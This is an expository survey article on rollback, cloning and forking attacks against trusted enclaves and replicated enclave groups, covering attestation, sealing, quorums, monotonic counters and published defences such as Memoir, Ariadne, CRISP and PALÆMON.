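# Rollback and forking attacks on replicated groups of trusted enclaves

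## How enclaves prove their code and why they forget their state

A trusted enclave is a program, or a whole virtual machine, that a computer's processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Much of the literature calls this a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Enclaves let people run sensitive code on hardware that somebody else controls. The processor keeps the enclave's memory out of reach of the machine's owner and can sign a statement identifying the code inside, so a remote customer can check what is running without trusting the company that runs it. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a service that the messaging app Signal runs in enclaves in a public cloud to guard its users' backup keys. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers whether enclaves could also help outsiders verify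 what AI companies do with their chips.

An enclave loses its memory whenever it stops. Data it saved to disk survives, but the machine's owner controls the disk. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that an attacker can replace the saved data with an older version without detection. A rollback attack restarts an enclave from this outdated state. A forking attack maintains two diverging versions of one history and shows them to different clients. Neither attack requires breaking the processor's isolation. The operator, meaning whoever controls the machines, disks, network and restarts, is best placed to attempt them.

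### Starting an enclave and checking its code

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a single process. Intel has dropped them from its latest desktop processors but still offers them on servers. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes the life of an SGX enclave step by step, and its outline is still accurate.

The operator's own untrusted system copies the enclave's code and data into protected memory, and nothing stops it from copying something else. During loading, the processor logs the contents of each page of memory, its position and its security flags. The enclave's measurement is a SHA-256 hash of that log, a short fingerprint that changes if any entry changes. Once loading ends, the processor locks the measurement. If an operator altered one byte of the program, the enclave would still run, but anyone who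 compared its measurement with the original's would see a difference. The processor also records a hash of the public key that signed the program, which usually identifies the developer.

The measurement therefore describes the enclave before it has done anything. A year of password changes and payments leaves it exactly as it was.

SGX programs ship without secrets. A customer supplies them only after attestation, a procedure that uses the hardware to verify the code. The customer sends a challenge containing a random number. The enclave generates a new key pair and requests a report from the processor. The report contains the enclave's measurement and a hash of the new public key and the answer to the challenge. A special Intel enclave on the same machine checks that the report came from this processor and signs it with a key that Intel's infrastructure certifies. The customer verifies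 the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, checks the random number, and encrypts the secrets to the enclave's public key.

The random number rules out a replay of an earlier attestation. The customer learns that an enclave with the right code is running now, on a genuine processor, and holds the private key that matches the public one, but not how many such enclaves are running. As Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Forking Way*, SGX offers no way to tell apart two enclaves that run the same program on the same machine. Intel acknowledges this limitation, according to Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*. A customer who remembers the public key can recognise the enclave that holds the matching private key, but the enclave loses that private key when it stops, unless it has saved it.

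### Saving state and reading it back

An enclave saves data by sealing it. The processor derives a key from a chip-specific secret and the enclave's identity, and the enclave uses this key to encrypt the data and add an authentication tag before the data goes to the operator's disk. A different program, or the same program on another machine, gets a different key.

The developer chooses which identity the key depends on. If it depends on the measurement, it is available, in the words of Anati and colleagues, to "any instance of this exact enclave" and to nothing else. If it depends on the developer's signature, other programs from the same developer can open the data too, which makes upgrades possible. For that case SGX adds a security version number, and an enclave can obtain keys for its own version and earlier ones but not for later ones. The developer can thus prevent old, vulnerable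 code from opening data that the repaired code has written. Up-to-date code can still open outdated data, because upgrades require it.

Users of Signal's service protect their backup keys with a short PIN, and the enclave limits wrong guesses by keeping a count in saved state. Suppose it seals the count after every wrong guess, and the machine reboots when the count is nine. The operator's system starts the same code on the same chip, so the measurement matches and the processor derives the same sealing key. The enclave requests its file from the disk, and the file decrypts with a valid tag. But an older file, sealed with the same key when the count was two, would also decrypt with a valid tag. The enclave can't tell which file is newer because its memory was lost in the reboot.

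The obvious fixes fail for the same reason. The enclave could detect an old file by keeping a hash of the latest one in memory, but *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) observes that the hash is lost with the rest of the memory when the enclave stops. If the hash were stored on disk, the operator could replace it as easily as the file. A date inside the file shows when the enclave wrote it, but not whether it wrote a newer one later. Attesting the enclave again yields the same measurement whichever file the operator supplies.

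Attestation establishes which code started, and sealing controls which code can read the saved data. Neither shows that the data is the latest or that the instance reading it is the only one. To establish both, the enclave needs memory that survives a restart and that the operator cannot set back. Anati and colleagues noted in 2013 that protection against replayed data would need a further service, such as a monotonic counter, which software can raise but never lower. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, still treats rollback on untrusted servers as a severe and practical threat.

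### Confidential virtual machines

Newer processors from AMD (SEV-SNP) and Intel (TDX) can isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The main attraction is that developers no longer have to write their software specially for the enclave.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines steps for AMD processors that closely resemble those of SGX. The hypervisor, the operator's software for running virtual machines, supplies the initial contents of memory, and firmware on a separate security processor hashes them into a launch measurement. The virtual machine can request a signed report at any time and include 512 bits that it chooses, enough for the hash of a public key. It can also request a derived key, and *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists sealing as one use for it.

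AMD goes a little further than Intel did with SGX in making instances distinguishable. The firmware gives each instance a report ID, which the instance keeps for its lifetime and which appears in all its reports, so a verifier who tracks these IDs can tell two running copies apart. However, the firmware does not include the ID when it derives a key. It always includes a root key, the privilege level, some data from the hypervisor and the key that signed the machine's identity; the virtual machine may add its measurement, its security policy and version numbers. A second instance launched in the same way therefore gets the same key and can open the same disk. A new report ID also does not show whether the operator has replaced a crashed instance or started another one beside it.

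AMD also allows a root key that isn't tied to one machine. The key may come from the chip or from a migration agent, a separate confidential virtual machine that manages moves between computers. If it comes from the agent, the key moves with the customer's virtual machine, and the customer has to trust the agent as well.

None of this ensures that the disk is current. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes security-conscious developers who move unmodified applications into confidential virtual machines, believing that the hardware guarantees confidentiality and integrity, although the operator can still attach an earlier version of the disk. These developers are arguably worse off than SGX programmers, who have to write the code that seals and reloads state and so have a reason to ask whether that state is current. Someone running an ordinary database in a confidential virtual machine may never have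 a reason to ask. Intel TDX differs in its details but belongs to the same class, and Angel and colleagues point out that trusted execution environments in general do not provide persistent state.

### What the operator can and cannot do

Research on these attacks assumes a powerful operator. In the model of Brandenburger and colleagues, the operator can start, stop and restart an enclave at any time and run several instances at once. It supplies everything the enclave reads from disk and can return any version the enclave ever stored. It also relays all messages, so it can delay, reorder, drop or repeat them. An encrypted channel between client and enclave prevents the operator from reading or forging messages, but not from withholding them. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, also assumes that the operator controls the power supply and can cut power to an enclave at any moment, including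 halfway through saving its state.

The operator cannot read or change the enclave's memory, alter the code without changing the measurement, or forge a signature or a sealed file. On SGX, the operator also cannot copy a live enclave, because the hardware prevents one enclave from using another's encrypted memory pages. A duplicate must start from the program and whatever is on disk. These limits assume sound hardware. Most of this literature leaves out physical attacks, though Angel and colleagues concede that current enclaves do not withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine.

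Refusing service does not count as an attack because, as Parno and colleagues point out, the adversary can always turn the computer off. No protocol running on the operator's machines can prevent this. Refusal also alerts the client that something is wrong, while an answer computed from last week's state gives no such warning. Designers therefore accept defences that halt when they cannot rule out an attack, even though a hostile operator can trigger the halt at will.

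### State continuity

Sealing does not provide state continuity, which Parno and colleagues explain as resuming, after any interruption, in the same state as before. In notation that follows Wilde and colleagues, an enclave begins in state s₀, receives an input i₁ and computes a new state s₁ = f(s₀, i₁). The next input takes it to s₂ = f(s₁, i₂), and so on. State continuity holds if the enclave always resumes from the last state in this chain and no state ever has two different successors.

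Parno and colleagues divide the requirement into safety and liveness, a standard distinction in distributed systems. Safety here means that an adversary cannot force the enclave into an invalid state, such as a negative number of guesses, or into a valid state by an invalid step. Lowering the count of wrong guesses from nine to two is an invalid step, but two is a valid count, so checks on the content of a saved file cannot catch the change.

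Liveness means that the service eventually answers. For a single enclave, this requires that a crash not leave the program permanently unable to continue. An enclave that never restarted after an interruption would be safe but useless, and much of the difficulty in designing defences comes from wanting both safety and liveness when power cuts are ordinary events. Angel and colleagues conclude that only safety needs trusted code, because a hostile provider can defeat liveness anyway and an honest one can maintain it with ordinary software.

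### Replicas and quorums

Important services rarely depend on one machine. They run several replicas, enclaves that hold the same state for the same service, so that clients still get answers when one machine fails or goes down for maintenance. With replicas, the state can also survive the restart of any one enclave, because the others still hold it in memory.

A replicated service needs a rule for when an operation is complete, since waiting for every replica would let a single failure stop the service. The usual rule is to wait for replies from a quorum, which is a fixed number of replicas. With n replicas and a quorum of q, any two quorums share at least 2q − n members, so any two majorities share at least one. If a write reached one majority and a later read consults another, some replica took part in both and can supply the new value.

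How many replicas this takes depends on how they fail. A replica that crashes stops responding. If up to f of n replicas may crash, the service can wait for at most n − f answers, and two quorums of that size overlap in at least n − 2f members. The overlap must contain at least one replica, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Surviving one crash therefore takes three replicas, and surviving two takes five. A Byzantine replica may do anything, including giving different answers to different clients. The overlap must then contain at least one honest replica even if f of its members are Byzantine, so n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one Byzantine replica takes four replicas in total, tolerating two takes seven, and the protocols are more complex than those for crashes.

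Even if the hardware guarantees that each enclave replica runs the right code, a hostile operator can do more than crash it. Dinis, at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, shows that the operator can restart a replica from old state, which protocols for crashes do not cover because the replica has not simply stopped. Protocols for arbitrary misbehaviour need more replicas and guard against far more than this one can do, since it still runs the correct code. Suppose a write reaches two of three replicas, A and B. The operator restarts B from an earlier disk, and a client then reads from B and C. The two majorities overlap in B, but B no longer holds the write.

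## Rollback, cloning and partition

An operator can make one enclave produce two histories by restarting or duplicating it. Wilde and colleagues describe both with the state function s₁ = f(s₀, i₁).

To roll back the enclave, the operator lets it process i₁ and save s₁ to disk, then restarts it and supplies the file that holds s₀ instead of the file that holds s₁. The enclave resumes from s₀. When it receives i₂, it computes f(s₀, i₂) instead of f(s₁, i₂), so the effect of i₁ is lost.

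In a cloning attack, the operator runs two instances of the same program, E and E′, and gives both the state s₀. It sends i₁ to E, which moves to f(s₀, i₁), and i₂ to E′, which moves to f(s₀, i₂). Neither instance has read an outdated file, because s₀ was the latest state when each started.

Either way, s₀ now has two successors. The result is a fork: two histories that share a past and then diverge. Each looks valid to anyone who sees only that one. Clones can extend both branches at once. Brandenburger and colleagues note that even if the processor could run only one instance, the operator could alternate between branches by repeatedly stopping it, swapping the saved state and restarting it. Forking with a single instance always involves at least one rollback, but clones can create a fork without any.

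To fork an enclave that already has rollback protection, the operator must have two clones running at the same time between two updates of the state (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2023, *No Forking Way*). If enclave E processes two inputs and saves the resulting state s₂ before its clone E′ starts, E′ reads s₂ and continues from there, so the history does not fork.

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Wilde and colleagues treat forking as the outcome and rollback and cloning as two routes to it. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) calls the whole family "instantiation attacks", because they all require an operator who can freely start enclaves. In the basic rollback that Wilde and colleagues describe, the saved file is old, but the program is current and the hardware is intact. "Rollback" also has other meanings. *On Securing the Software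 Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) distinguishes state rollback from software rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old version of the program with known flaws to reach data sealed under that version. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, add hardware rollback, in which someone with physical access to the memory bus replaces pages of a running enclave's memory with older ones.

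### Who sees which history

A partition divides the clients, or the members of a group, so that messages from one part do not reach the others. The operator usually needs one to deceive clients with a fork. Because the operator relays every message, it can choose which instance each client reaches, and each client then sees only the operations of others on the same instance. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that in a network with no limit on message delays, clients cannot detect the separation unless they communicate directly.

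*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an enclave that manages a bank account with a balance of 300. The enclave pays 100 to one user and 200 to another, leaving nothing. The operator then restarts it from the first file, which restores the balance to 300, and the enclave pays 100 to a third user, bringing the total paid to 400. Each recipient has seen a valid payment from an attested enclave, and the three could discover the excess only by comparing their payments. *ROTE* also describes a version with two instances, in which the operator routes all updates to one and all reads to the other, so clients' updates never change what they read.

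Partition alone does not create a fork. If the operator cuts off half the clients of a single enclave, those clients get no service. If the operator partitions a group of replicas with intact state, at most one side can hold a majority, and any side without one stops. Partition becomes dangerous when combined with rollback or cloning, which allow both sides to continue.

### Copies with and without memory

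Live cloning copies a running program and everything in its memory, while non-live cloning copies only the code and the saved state. A live clone would be much more dangerous because it would hold the keys of every open session and any private key that the original had never written to disk.

SGX blocks live cloning. Briongos and colleagues explain that the processor records which enclave owns each page of protected memory and aborts any access that violates that ownership.

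No such barrier prevents non-live cloning on one machine. The operator can start as many instances of a program as the machine has resources for. They all derive the same sealing key, so each can open whatever any other has sealed. If a customer attests one instance and sends it a secret, and the instance seals the secret to disk, all its clones on that machine can read it, even though the customer attested only one enclave and did so correctly.

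Sealing confines the saved state to one machine, because a clone on another machine gets a different key. A non-live clone also lacks anything the original kept only in memory. Designers use both limits.

### Ten guesses at a four-digit PIN

Suppose an enclave protects a user's secret with a four-digit PIN and stops accepting guesses after ten wrong ones. It seals the secret and the count of wrong guesses in one file. If the user chose the PIN at random, an attacker who stays within this limit has a 10 in 10,000 chance, or 0.1 percent, of guessing it.

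The operator keeps a copy of the file from when the count was zero. It submits ten guesses, restarts the enclave with the old file and submits ten more. Trying all 10,000 PINs takes 1,000 batches, so the operator needs at most 999 restarts, and on average about half that many for a random PIN. Saving the new count before checking the guess stops the operator from gaining a free guess by cutting the power between the two steps, but it doesn't prevent this attack, because the operator can still restore the old file.

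An operator who uses clones does not need an old file. While the count in the latest state is still zero, the operator starts 1,000 instances, which all read the current file, and gives each one a different set of ten PINs. Every instance enforces the limit correctly, but together they try every PIN. A smaller machine limited to 100 instances covers 1,000 PINs, which raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 10 percent without any rollback. The operator can also combine cloning with rollback.

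| Method | Instances | Restarts from old state | PINs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Rollback | 1 | 999 | 10,000 |
| Cloning | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Cloning and rollback | 100 | 900 (nine for each instance) | 10,000 |

Partition plays no part here. The operator submits the guesses itself, and there is no other client whose view it has to control.

The rollback version works on real devices, though the published cases concern phones and laptops rather than enclaves in a data centre. In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) reset the passcode limit of an iPhone 5c by restoring an earlier copy of its storage chip. Each restore allowed six more guesses and each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying every four-digit code would take at most 1,667 restores, or roughly 40 hours. Preparing copies of the chip in advance would cut this to about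 20 hours. The copies would only make each rollback quicker; they are not clones in the sense used for enclaves, because only one phone was making guesses. The weakness persists in current hardware. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) rolled back the stored attempt count on a Windows laptop and cut the worst-case search for a four-digit PIN from 69 days to 40 hours.

According to Connell and colleagues, the enclaves in Signal's key recovery service keep the guess counts only in memory and replicate them across several machines. The operator therefore has no old file to restore, and a newly started clone contains neither the count nor the secret. However, the data is lost if too many replicas stop at once. Signal accepts this risk and states that it would discard every secret rather than expose one. The threat model includes an insider who can start and stop machines at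 will, so the protection depends on whether such an insider can fork the group.

### Two groups on the same five machines

A service might have five replicas, A to E, each on its own machine, and count an operation as complete when three have answered. Any two majorities share at least one replica, which is supposed to rule out conflicting histories.

The operator starts a second instance of every replica, so the five machines now run ten enclaves, A to E and A′ to E′. The operator connects the original five to one another and to half the clients, and connects the five copies to one another and to the remaining clients. Each group can form its own majority of three and can continue after losing two members. A majority in one group may consist of A, B and C, and a majority in the other of C′, D′ and E′. Both include an enclave on the third machine, but C and C′ have separate memories, so a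 write stored in C is missing from C′. The overlap rule fails here because it depends on each replica existing only once.

The operator can fork the group without cloning every replica. Two quorums of size q out of n replicas must share at least 2q − n members, so cloning that many is enough. With five replicas, A to E, and a quorum of three, the operator needs to clone only one, such as C. A partition with A, B and C on one side and C′, D and E on the other then gives both sides a majority. This requires fewer clones than duplicating the whole group, but it is easier to notice because two members are missing from each side, and either side will halt if it loses another. With a full duplicate, every member responds, so the group appears normal.

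Rollback can achieve the same result in sequence. *Chimera* (2026) describes a replica that casts a vote, returns to an earlier state and votes again. If C votes with A and B for one value, restarts from an older file and then votes with D and E for a conflicting value, C's two votes give both values a majority.

These attacks work only if the copies can pass as members of the group. Many systems identify a replica by a key pair that it seals to disk so that it can recover after a crash. A clone on the same machine can open the file and sign messages as the original would. If the enclave instead uses an ephemeral identity, a new key pair generated at each start and never saved, the clone has a different key and the other members can refuse it. Wilde and colleagues note that somebody then has to maintain the list of current keys, removing the old key whenever an enclave crashes and adding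 the new one when it restarts.

When a group first forms, it has no membership list yet. The operator can then start two groups, each with a consistent list of its own members, and nothing marks either as the real one. ROTE uses a group of enclaves to protect other enclaves from rollback. According to *No Forking Way*, it is vulnerable at this stage and relies on a trusted administrator to set the group up. If the operator forks the protecting group, it can then fork every application that depends on that group.

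How much the operator gains from a second group depends on what data it contains. A second group for a service like Signal's would start with empty memory, so it would offer no extra guesses at a user's secret unless the user's phone also stored the secret there. A group whose members seal their state is more vulnerable, because the copies start with everything up to the last save.

If group membership is open to any enclave with the right measurement, the operator can attack the group without dividing it. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* describes an attacker who clones the replicas that hold a minority state until they outnumber the rest, and isolates other replicas when necessary. A fixed membership list prevents this, as long as the operator cannot duplicate the members on it.

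### Enclaves without state and enclaves with counters

Rollback requires an old state to return to, so an enclave is immune to it if it saves nothing or saves only something that never changes, such as a signing key. An operator can still benefit from cloning such an enclave. Wilde and colleagues give the example of an enclave that completes a task and then draws a random number, where a high enough number wins its operator the right to add the next block to a blockchain. The operator runs many copies and submits the highest number. If each instance wins with a probability of 1 percent, 100 instances produce at least one winner with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

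The operator could also run a single instance 100 times in succession. That would not be a rollback either, because every run starts from the blank state that the designer intended. The operator's advantage comes from seeing several results and choosing among them, so it has none if the enclave always returns the same answer to the same input.

Monotonic counters protect against rollback but not against cloning. In the usual design, the enclave raises a counter whenever it saves its state, stores the new value in the file and compares that value with the counter after a restart. The enclave rejects an old file because its value is lower than the counter, but two clones that start from the latest file both pass the check. Ephemeral identities distinguish one clone from another but do not show whether the state a clone has loaded is old. A service with saved state therefore needs protection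 against both attacks.

### A survey of 72 applications

Briongos and colleagues looked for this mistake in published designs. Their January 2026 survey extends their 2023 paper, *No Forking Way*, and covers 72 SGX applications from two curated lists of SGX research and open-source projects. They left out libraries, frameworks, attacks and anything without documentation. For each application, they asked whether rollback or cloning would let an attacker meaningfully exploit the enclave's state, not counting denial of service alone.

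Fourteen of the surveyed applications, about 20 percent, were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters and were safe from rollback. Seven saved no state, so there was nothing to roll back. The remaining four were vulnerable to both attacks. A count of the survey's individual verdicts gives only six applications vulnerable to rollback, less than half the number vulnerable to cloning. Nine of the applications vulnerable to cloning were among the survey's 14 databases and key-value stores. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable to cloning, but that verdict covers exploits of each application's state, not whether an operator could make a second copy of a training run.

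Briongos and colleagues sort the vulnerable applications into three classes. Five of the applications are key-value stores that keep essential data in memory. One of these, Aria, lets several clients share a store in the cloud. To attack it, the operator starts two instances and connects one client to each. The first client writes a value under a key, the second writes a newer value under the same key, and both receive confirmation. When the first client reads the key again, it gets its own old value. Aria protects against outdated entries with a counter for each entry and a hash tree over all the counters, but the two instances share no state. Each checks entries against its own tree, which is consistent, so neither detects the attack.

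Seven applications save their state so that it survives a restart. Clones of these applications can start from the same saved state, which gives the operator more ways to attack. A client whose connection moves from one instance to another will assume that the enclave has crashed and recovered, and will attest the replacement successfully. BI-SGX, which lets researchers run computations on other people's private data, is one of these applications. It stores each item under an index, and an earlier team had found that the operator could return the wrong item for a given index. That team proposed taking the index from a monotonic counter and sealing it with the data, so that no two items could share an index. In 2023 Briongos and colleagues defeated the repaired version with two instances. Each instance received a different item and incremented the counter, and the operator paused whichever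 was ahead until the other had caught up. Both then read the same value from the counter. The operator now had two validly sealed items for one index and could choose which of them a researcher's computation would use.

The last two applications are proxies that hide which client made which request. PrivaTube is a video service in which an enclave mixes many viewers' requests before passing them to the server's database. To attack it, the operator gives each viewer a separate instance and watches which video each instance requests. The attack is unusual in that it violates viewers' privacy but still returns the right videos, so clients who compared their answers would find no contradiction.

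The 20 percent figure describes these two lists and is not an estimate for services in use. The lists contain many research prototypes, and 55 of the 148 projects in the relevant categories had no proper design documentation. The analysis also relies largely on documents, and 42 of the 72 applications had no complete open-source implementation to check. The 2026 survey describes starting from the paper that introduced each application, whereas the 2023 paper says its researchers examined source code where it was available. Both report the same results. Briongos and colleagues did build the attack on BI-SGX, though they implemented the repair themselves and synchronised the two instances by hand. They also built CloneBuster, which detects clones through their shared processor cache.

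A finished system can apply only part of a protection described in its design document, so the true number may be higher. The survey lists the blockchain platform Phala as safe from cloning because it relies on a ledger. But in 2024 Wilde and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey, had already reported a cloning attack on Phala that let an operator run two instances of a contract and choose which one answered a client.

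## Counters kept on a single machine

An enclave with a monotonic counter numbers each state it saves and, after a restart, accepts only a file whose number matches the counter. In the PIN example, the file from before the first guess might carry the number 40. After ten guesses and ten saves, the counter is at 50. The old file still has a valid seal, but its number no longer matches the counter, so the enclave stops.

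The scheme works only if the enclave never seals two different states under the same number. Otherwise, both files would pass the check. Power cuts make this harder to guarantee.

### Power cuts between the two steps

Saving takes two steps, writing the file and raising the counter, and the operator can cut the power between them.

Suppose the enclave raises the counter first, to 51, and the power fails before file 51 reaches the disk. Every file on the disk now carries a number of 50 or less, so the enclave permanently rejects them all. Parno and colleagues point out that an ordinary crash can cause this without an attacker.

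Suppose instead that the enclave writes file 51 first and the power fails while the counter is still at 50. If the disk still holds file 50, the enclave can resume from it, and an honest operator loses one update. A hostile operator can send input i₁, let the enclave write file 51, cut the power, restart from file 50 and send i₂. The enclave then writes a second file numbered 51 and raises the counter. Both files match the counter, so the operator can restart from either one. If the enclave also reveals its answer before raising the counter, the operator can read the answer, cut the power and try another input, as often as it likes.

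Parno and colleagues designed Memoir to survive crashes without allowing this. Memoir predates SGX, but its method also applies to SGX. Memoir replaces the number with a hash of every request the enclave has received. Starting from H₀ = 0, the value after request rₙ is Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ), where ‖ joins two strings. The hash takes up only a few bytes of protected memory, however long the history grows.

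A request then goes through these steps:

1. The operator's software writes the latest sealed state and the new request to disk, and passes both to the enclave.
2. The enclave checks that the state carries the hash in protected memory.
3. It updates the protected hash to include the new request.
4. It carries out the request, seals the new state and returns the answer.

If the power fails after step 3, the new state is lost, but the disk still holds the previous state and the request. The enclave hashes the two together and compares the result with the protected value. Any other request would produce a different hash, so a match means the enclave had already accepted this one and can safely run it again.

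Memoir requires the enclave to be deterministic, so running the request again from the same state always gives the same answer and reveals nothing new. The enclave draws its random numbers from a generator whose seed is part of the sealed state, and it receives the time as an input.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because the time an enclave takes can reveal its answer. If a wrong password takes longer to reject, an operator could wait for the delay, cut the power and guess again. Once the protected hash includes the guess, a restart can only repeat that guess. Parno and colleagues rejected a more conventional two-stage scheme for a similar reason. In that scheme, the enclave hands over an encrypted result and commits to it later, but the operator could use the size of the result and the time it took to decide whether to let the commit happen. Parno and colleagues also wrote a 5,816-step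 machine-checked proof of Memoir's safety.

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) requires less of the hardware. Once an enclave has accepted an input, Ariadne ensures that the enclave either continues with that input or never advances, and that an unexpected power cut cannot leave it stuck. Each update flips a single bit of permanent memory, the theoretical minimum, which matters because the memory chips that hold counters wear out. An ordinary binary counter flips four bits when it goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), but other codes change only one bit at every step.

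### Intel's counters and what replaced them

SGX once provided its own counters, up to 256 for each enclave. They were stored outside the processor, in flash memory that the machine's startup firmware also used. In 2017 Matetic and colleagues measured 80 to 250 milliseconds for each increment and 60 to 140 milliseconds for each read, depending on the model. The memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in three days, and one that saved every minute would reach it in two years.

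Matetic and colleagues also found that anyone could delete all the counters by reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the mainboard battery. Deletion does not by itself permit a rollback. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) explains that each counter's identifier includes a random part, so nobody can delete a counter and recreate it under the same identifier with a lower value. An enclave that cannot find its counter should therefore stop, and its data is lost. The danger is that a program will instead create a new counter and carry on.

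A counter that returns to zero is more dangerous, because the operator may be able to increment it through ordinary use until it matches an old file. Intel documents this weakness in the counters that other programs can use through its management engine, a small separate processor on many PCs. On machines that store these counters in ordinary firmware flash, clearing the firmware settings resets them to zero, and machines without a battery have no replay protection.

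Intel dropped SGX counters from Linux with version 2.9 of its development kit, though it still lists them as supported on Windows 10. Servers cannot use them, because Intel does not provide the enclave that manages them on server hardware, so an SGX enclave in a data centre needs another source of counters. According to a reply on Intel's community forum, the counters were held in the management engine, which almost no servers contain. The reply also says that Intel no longer supports the counters on any platform, which contradicts Intel's Windows 10 listing.

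One place to keep a counter is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the mainboard. Intel notes that some cloud providers use it for this purpose. Another is replay-protected flash, a region of some storage chips with a built-in write counter. In *CRISP*, Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) compared the options and chose flash.

| Counter | Time to write | Time to read | Writes before it fails | Source |
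|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million | Matetic and colleagues |
| TPM permanent memory, 2011 | 34–82 ms | 10–15 ms | about 100,000 | Parno and colleagues |
| TPM counter | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | Hartono and colleagues |
| Replay-protected flash | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | 4.3 billion | Hartono and colleagues |

The TPM speed figures vary a good deal. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) gives roughly ten increments per second, or 100 milliseconds each, four times the 25 milliseconds in the table. In 2011, the TPM specification required only one increment every five seconds. The devices differ more in endurance than in speed. At 25 milliseconds per increment, a TPM counter in constant use would wear out in two to ten hours, while the flash counter would last about 2.7 years at its full speed.

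Neither device is part of the processor, so the enclave reaches either one through the operator's software. The enclave needs a key shared with the device, or some other way to authenticate the device's answers. Otherwise, the operator could forge them. Hartono and colleagues assume that someone trustworthy installed that key. If the "TPM" is software that the cloud provider runs, the customer also has to ask what stops the provider from resetting it.

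### Sharing one increment among many writes

Waiting even 20 milliseconds for a counter increment is slow for a database, so CRISP, a system by Hartono and colleagues, confirms each write immediately and increments the counter later, once per batch. The operator can roll back any write in a batch until CRISP increments the counter. Hartono and colleagues put this window at up to 40 milliseconds, twice the time of one increment. However, in their test with a single-threaded program, a batch took 63 milliseconds on average to become protected and covered about 206 writes.

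An application can close the window by calling a function that waits for the counter to catch up. If it does so before reporting a result to anyone, a rollback destroys nothing that a client was relying on. But waiting greatly slows a program that does little except write. Calling the function after 1 percent of writes cut the same program's throughput to 31 percent of its former level. Without these calls, a MariaDB database on CRISP ran at 83 percent of its normal speed. These tests used a simulated flash counter, set to the latencies in the table, so they do not show how a real device would behave.

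CRISP does not solve the crash problem. If the machine fails after the program has written its file but before the counter has increased, the number in the file does not match the counter, and the program cannot restart from that data.

### Two instances and one counter

Clones that start from the latest file all pass the counter check, and the resulting fork can last longer if the enclave saves less often. Suppose instances A and B both start from file 50 while the counter is at 50. If the enclave saves once an hour and neither instance checks the counter again until its next save, the operator has an hour to use the fork.

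The next save may not reveal it either. A raises the counter to 51 and writes file 51. B then raises the counter to 52 and writes file 52. Only B's file now matches the counter, so A's updates are lost at the next restart. B will discover the other instance and can halt if it checks that its increment produced 51, but not if it just stores whatever value the counter returns. In either case, B may already have answered clients from a state that lacked A's updates.

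### PALÆMON's single-instance rule

PALÆMON, a service described by Gregor and colleagues, uses the counter to control startup rather than saves. It stores secrets for other enclaves and a hash of each one's files, so that those enclaves can detect a rollback of their own disks. One early user sold machine-learning software and wanted to limit how many models a customer could train with it, but a customer who could roll back the software could exceed that limit.

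PALÆMON keeps a version number v in its encrypted database and, on starting, exits unless v matches a hardware counter c. Suppose both are 7. PALÆMON then raises c to 8 and checks that the result is exactly v + 1 before it accepts any requests. If the operator now starts a second instance, that instance reads v = 7 and c = 8 and exits. If two instances start at the same moment, both may pass the first check, but at most one can read the counter at 8. The other reads 9 and exits.

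While PALÆMON runs, it can save its database any number of times without changing the counter, because it is the only instance and holds the current state in memory. When ordered to shut down, it stops taking requests, finishes those in progress and raises v to 8. The numbers then match again, so the next start succeeds. Sealing ties the database key to one machine, so the operator cannot avoid the rule by starting the second instance elsewhere.

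PALÆMON increments a hardware counter once per run instead of once per update. Gregor and colleagues measured 13 increments per second with SGX's own counters. Applications that kept a counter in an ordinary file protected by PALÆMON incremented it about 100,000 times as fast.

This protection prevents PALÆMON from recovering after a crash. If the power fails during the run, v stays at 7 and c at 8, just as when a second instance starts, so no instance will ever open that database again. Gregor and colleagues treat every crash as an attack. They expect well-maintained machines with backup power, and a switch to another PALÆMON service after an unplanned outage. They had not yet found a way to also keep the service available. An operator who can cut the power can therefore make everything stored on that machine unusable, but still cannot roll it back or fork it.

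A faster version of Memoir, by Parno and colleagues, also depends on backup power. It keeps the running hash in a TPM register that a reboot clears, and copies it to permanent memory just before the machine shuts down. During the run, a separate bit in permanent memory marks the copy as out of date. If the operator cuts both main and backup power, the bit remains set and the enclave will not continue. Because this version writes to permanent memory only twice per boot, Parno and colleagues estimate that the chip would last more than 136 years. Writing once a second would wear it out in under 28 hours.

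### Moving to a machine with fresh counters

Cloud providers routinely move virtual machines between computers, but a counter stays with its hardware. Alder and colleagues show that this makes both rollback and forking possible again if the enclave's saved files can move without the counter. Normal SGX sealing ties the files to one machine, but an enclave that is meant to migrate needs a key that works on both the old machine and the new one.

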